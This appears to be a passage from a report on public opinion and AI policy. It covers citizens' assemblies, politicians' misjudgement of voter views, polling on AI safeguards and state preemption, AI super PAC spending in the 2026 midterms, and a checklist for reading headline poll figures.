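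Assemblies of 30 to 40 people can write good recommendations, but they are too small to show what percentage of the population would agree after going through the same process. In a random sample of 40 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and with 29 people the margin is about 18.

The last requirement is to ask participants again later, preferably after people have started paying or something has gone wrong. Ireland would have been an ideal case in 2026, after the fuel protests. Asking the 60 members who said yes in 2017 whether they still supported the tax would have shown whether deliberation had given them a lasting reason to pay or the 80% had reflected only the temporary effect of two weekends together.

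Assemblies could even use real money. The Texas participants received between $150 and $200 for attending. Members of an AI assembly could end by voting on whether each of them should give up $20 of their fee to support an independent laboratory that tests AI models. The sum is small and the vote would not settle national policy, but it would show the organisers how members vote when their own money is at stake.

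### Objections

The most serious objection is that organisers decide which consequences participants consider. The Irish vote would have meant something different if the question about the amount had stayed on the ballot. In an assembly on AI, organisers could, without lying, make testing look like a small burden by writing a briefing that lists inspectors' salaries but not the delay to a cancer drug. They could also make testing look reckless by dwelling on the delay and leaving out the possibility of a disaster.

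The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is for even well-intentioned organisers to avoid influencing the outcome. A professor from the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped to fund the assembly, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. One of the assembly's 20 proposals was later for lasting research funding, with EPFL named as an example recipient. Members rated the organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and research funding is a sensible thing to want, but an assembly run by a trade union might have produced different proposals.

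A balanced committee reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In Texas, everyone with a stake in electricity had an organisation to speak for them. But no organisation speaks for patients who will need a drug that AI hasn't discovered yet, or for people whom a safeguard would save from a fatal accident, so the organisers have to choose who represents them.

Sceptics also doubt that a random group should judge technical matters at all. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) is favourable to assemblies but asks where they are particularly well suited to AI, rather than assuming they always are. An assembly is a poor place to decide which test reveals that a model can help build a weapon. But how much delay or expense to accept for a given reduction in that danger is a question of values, which experts have no special claim to answer. On this division of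 labour, that question most needs the public's input, yet AI assemblies have so far left it out.

Finally, an assembly's conclusions depend on which countries its members come from. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, British participants clearly preferred safety to innovation, while Indian and Chinese participants were almost evenly split. India and China would have about a third of the seats in a global assembly that matched the world's population. Landemore's assembly might therefore choose a faster pace than campaigners in London or Washington hope for, perhaps for good reasons, since poorer countries have more to gain from growth.

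## How politicians read the public mandate on AI

Politicians judge what voters want from polls, letters, lobbyists and election results, and they often misjudge it. Few will ever see what a citizens' assembly thinks of a costly AI safeguard.

### How far politicians misjudge opinion

In 2014, a group of 1,858 American state legislators and candidates guessed what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared the guesses with a survey of about 56,000 people.

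| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented workers | 46% | 37% |
| Employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

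On all seven issues, politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but Democrats made the same mistake. Politicians' guesses of support for a policy tended to be higher in districts where actual support was higher, even though they misjudged how popular the policy was.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

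Politicians' largest error was underestimating support for background checks by 36 points, the same size as the gap between estimated support and actual votes in Nevada's 2016 referendum. A guess of 48% was wrong about opinion but nearly matched that vote, so some politicians may have been predicting a referendum result. That can't explain the whole pattern, because politicians overestimated support for letting police question suspected illegal immigrants, which would also have changed the law.

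Politicians elsewhere do little better. In interviews in 2018 and 2019, 488 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany estimated public support for about eight proposals in their own country. They were wrong by 17.6 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for ordinary citizens doing the same task. They misidentified the majority position 29% of the time, mostly on proposals where at least 60% of the public took the same side. Their estimates for their own party's voters were wrong by about 20 points. Most politicians in these countries and in Switzerland also thought the public was more conservative than it was.

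Members of Congress depend on their staff for much of their information about public opinion. In August 2016, 101 senior congressional aides estimated opinion in their member's district or state. Of these, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides with long experience and aides whose member faced a close race were no more accurate than the others. Those who relied more on business groups than on mass-membership groups such as unions tended to be less accurate. Fewer than 10% of the aides invited took part, though they resembled the rest in most respects.

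Carbon limits are the closest of these issues to an AI testing law, because both impose costs on a few companies that lobby hard. If the same pattern held, aides would underestimate support for AI rules. But majorities of both parties think AI is developing too quickly, so it isn't clear whether believing that voters are conservative would raise or lower a politician's estimate of that support.

### What officials think about AI

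No study appears to have asked officials to estimate public support for an AI safeguard. Surveys have asked officials for their own views, which are relevant because people tend to assume that others agree with them. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, a researcher described this tendency as strong among unelected elites. The congressional aides showed it too, as the errors of a policy's supporters and opponents differed by 17 to 36 points, depending on the issue.

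Local officials in the United States became more supportive of AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), support rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and a majority of Republicans came to support it. However, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed about AI. These figures are three years old, and officials have since had to deal with data centres and AI scams.

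Ohio legislators were still unsure how to regulate AI in March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 legislators who answered a survey used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. A legislator who likes the technology and assumes that her constituents do too may underestimate how worried they are. One who has read a great deal about AI disasters may instead assume that voters would accept costs they have never considered.

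Governments can also ask the public directly. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. Even if they listened more closely, consultations would not fully show them what the public wants, because respondents choose to take part and may care far more about AI than other citizens do.

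### Using a poll as consent to any cost

Campaigners commission polls partly to persuade politicians that a policy is safe to support. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails", while 6% preferred no regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that polled voters in political battlegrounds favoured a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test, and suggested that lawmakers would face growing pressure to support legislation.

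A large majority is a good reason to write a bill, but legislators are wrong to use the same percentage to defend whatever the bill ends up costing. Suppose one bill makes developers report accidents and costs each household 10 cents a month, while another delays every new model by a year and costs each household $20 a month. Both are guardrails, so the sponsors of either bill could cite the 81%. Climate polling suggests that the second might not have majority support.

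Opponents of regulation use polls in the same way. FIRE, an American free-speech group, commissioned a Morning Consult survey and told legislators that the results were a "red flag" for new laws on AI-generated political content. Voters in the survey strongly supported putting free speech first when drafting AI rules, but 60% also said AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. A politician who read only FIRE's summary for legislators might have concluded that voters wanted no rules.

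### Dismissing support as empty

Politicians can also wrongly assume that people who haven't considered the trade-offs of AI safeguards don't care about AI risk. The fight over *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws, shows the danger of this assumption.

In 2025, President Trump's tax and spending bill included a 10-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that AI companies stood to gain from the provision, but that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed it. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

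Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that opposes preemption, cites a May 2025 survey in which nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, already opposed the moratorium. In the same survey, 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from making laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. The lower figure is the better guide to opinion of the moratorium itself.

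Public opinion doesn't fully explain the Senate vote. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and senators had to work with them afterwards. Keeping state laws also imposed no obvious cost on voters. The vote is therefore good evidence that broad support for AI rules can help block an unpopular measure, but weak evidence that such support could get an expensive one passed.

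Preemption was no more popular by June 2026. The AI Policy Institute found that 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them act until Congress passes federal rules. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar states. The 16% and the 50% together are two thirds of likely voters, and they might accept a single national standard, but most of them oppose removing state rules before a federal law replaces them. An AI company that wants uniform rules would probably get more public support by accepting a federal safety law than by asking for a moratorium on state rules.

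Congressional aides also preferred a compromise. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of survey respondents favoured a reasonable combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the same results in February. The survey recorded the aides' own opinions, so it doesn't show whether they knew what voters thought.

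Support also held up in a University of Maryland survey (2025), where majorities of both parties favoured five proposals before Congress for regulating AI even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. People who accept an objection to a rule and still support it have given it more thought than a critic of polls might assume.

### Why parties said little about automation

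Parties in the United States, Germany and Italy barely mentioned AI or automation in their platforms or social media posts, even though many people want rules on AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) investigated why parties had not competed over such rules, using a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the three countries.

Participants read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, or they read no statement. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

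But these speeches did not move people to act. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition than those who read nothing. The statements also reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, and that AI did not suit that purpose. Politicians may also have hesitated to take a position while AI's effects were so uncertain.

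The study included a rare comparison between what people said they would do about AI and what they did. Almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on Change.org. Some of those who didn't follow through may have been interested but disliked the extra clicks or signing in public. A politician who treated the 43% as committed activists would overestimate their number by a factor of about 14. Ignoring the 3% would also be a mistake, because 3% of American adults is millions of people, more than enough to decide close elections.

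The researchers collected their data before AI rose in the issue rankings in 2026, so a party that stays quiet now may be relying on outdated evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center argues that either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach to AI.

### The candidates and the money in 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which rival AI groups spent heavily. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, opposed strict rules. Public First supported candidates who wanted more regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, according to WYSU (2026).

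By late June, groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by groups favouring innovation, Fortune (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, says the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI regulation bill, lost his bid for the Democratic nomination for Congress.

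Bores's defeat doesn't show that Democrats in his district opposed AI regulation, because they were choosing between candidates, not voting on his bill. Bores said that the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports a different result in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after attacking AI money. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

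The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that researchers had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, and that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same in Texas, where the super PACs' money went mainly to Republicans. Voters who saw an advertisement about something else, funded by an AI company, could not have approved or rejected the company's views on regulation.

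Leading the Future's decision to leave AI out of its advertisements is some evidence of how campaign professionals read public opinion. If the group had believed that light regulation was popular, it would have had good reason to campaign on it. But campaigns also prefer to talk about what matters most to voters, which in 2026 was usually the cost of living.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI groups were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs in the general election lost.

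Many of them might have lost anyway, since Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. That anger probably did help in some places, but most voters in the AP Voter Poll put the economy or the state of democracy first, so AI is unlikely to have decided the national result. Voters can also separate an issue from a candidate, as Boulder City's did when they re-elected a mayor who had been open to a data centre.

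Politicians should be wary of the success rates that super PACs advertise. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A legislator who feared Fairshake because of its 92% success rate would overestimate how much its money could hurt her. AI groups can reach similarly high success rates by spreading money among safe candidates.

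### Demand for rules after rules pass

Even a politician who reads today's opinion correctly can't assume that it will last. In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. When government does less than people want, they ask for more, and as policy catches up, they ask for less. In symbols,

*D* = *W* − *P*

where *D* is a person's demand for more regulation, *W* is the amount she wants and *P* is the amount already in force. Demand can fall because *P* has risen, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

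Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict AI rules are. Of 100 voters, 10 want a strictness of 1, 20 want 3, 30 want 5, 25 want 7 and 15 want 9.

| Strictness of the rules in force | Want stricter rules | Want looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 |

A poll can show that voters want stricter AI rules without showing how much stricter. Suppose 90 voters want stricter rules, so a politician raises the level of strictness from 2 to 6, and 60 voters then want looser rules. Raising it only to 4 would have kept a majority on her side.

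Thermostatic reactions may also affect who contacts politicians. Broockman and Skovron mention them as one reason conservative activism surged during Barack Obama's presidency. If Congress passed a strict AI law, opponents would have more reason to call their representatives, while satisfied supporters might stop calling.

For AI, the desired level could rise too. A more powerful AI system or a serious accident might make people want stricter rules just as Congress passes them, which would keep demand high. Removing rules should increase demand. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, *P* would fall, and the model predicts that more people would demand federal regulation.

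Support for more rules can fall without people regretting the rules they already have. Stockholm's residents came to support their congestion charge, and Washington State's voters kept their carbon market, although people in either place might have opposed a higher price. After an AI law passes, pollsters should ask separately whether people want to keep it and whether they want more rules.

### A checklist for reading a poll

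Five checks can help a politician decide how much to conclude from a headline poll figure. The table applies them to the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

| Check | The 86% for an off switch |
|---|---|
| Did the question name a cost? | No. It mentioned neither higher prices nor interrupted services. |
| Did it say who would pay? | No. Respondents could assume that AI companies would. |
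| Did respondents hear the other side? | No. They agreed or disagreed with a single statement in favour. |
| How does the issue rank against others? | The question didn't ask. In October 2026, 21% of Americans put AI among their top five issues. |
| Who answered, and who paid? | An opt-in online sample of 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The sponsor campaigns for AI safety and wrote the questions. |

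The sample and the sponsor are the smallest problems with this poll. Even if they had inflated support by 15 points, 71% would still want an off switch. Support was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%), so a senator from either party could fairly say that most voters like the idea.

Leaving out the cost and who pays it matters much more, because those details could change voters' answers about a specific bill. Before claiming a mandate for a bill, the senator could show voters the strongest argument against it, then ask whether they would still support it if it added $5 a month to their household costs and could interrupt services they use for a day at a time.
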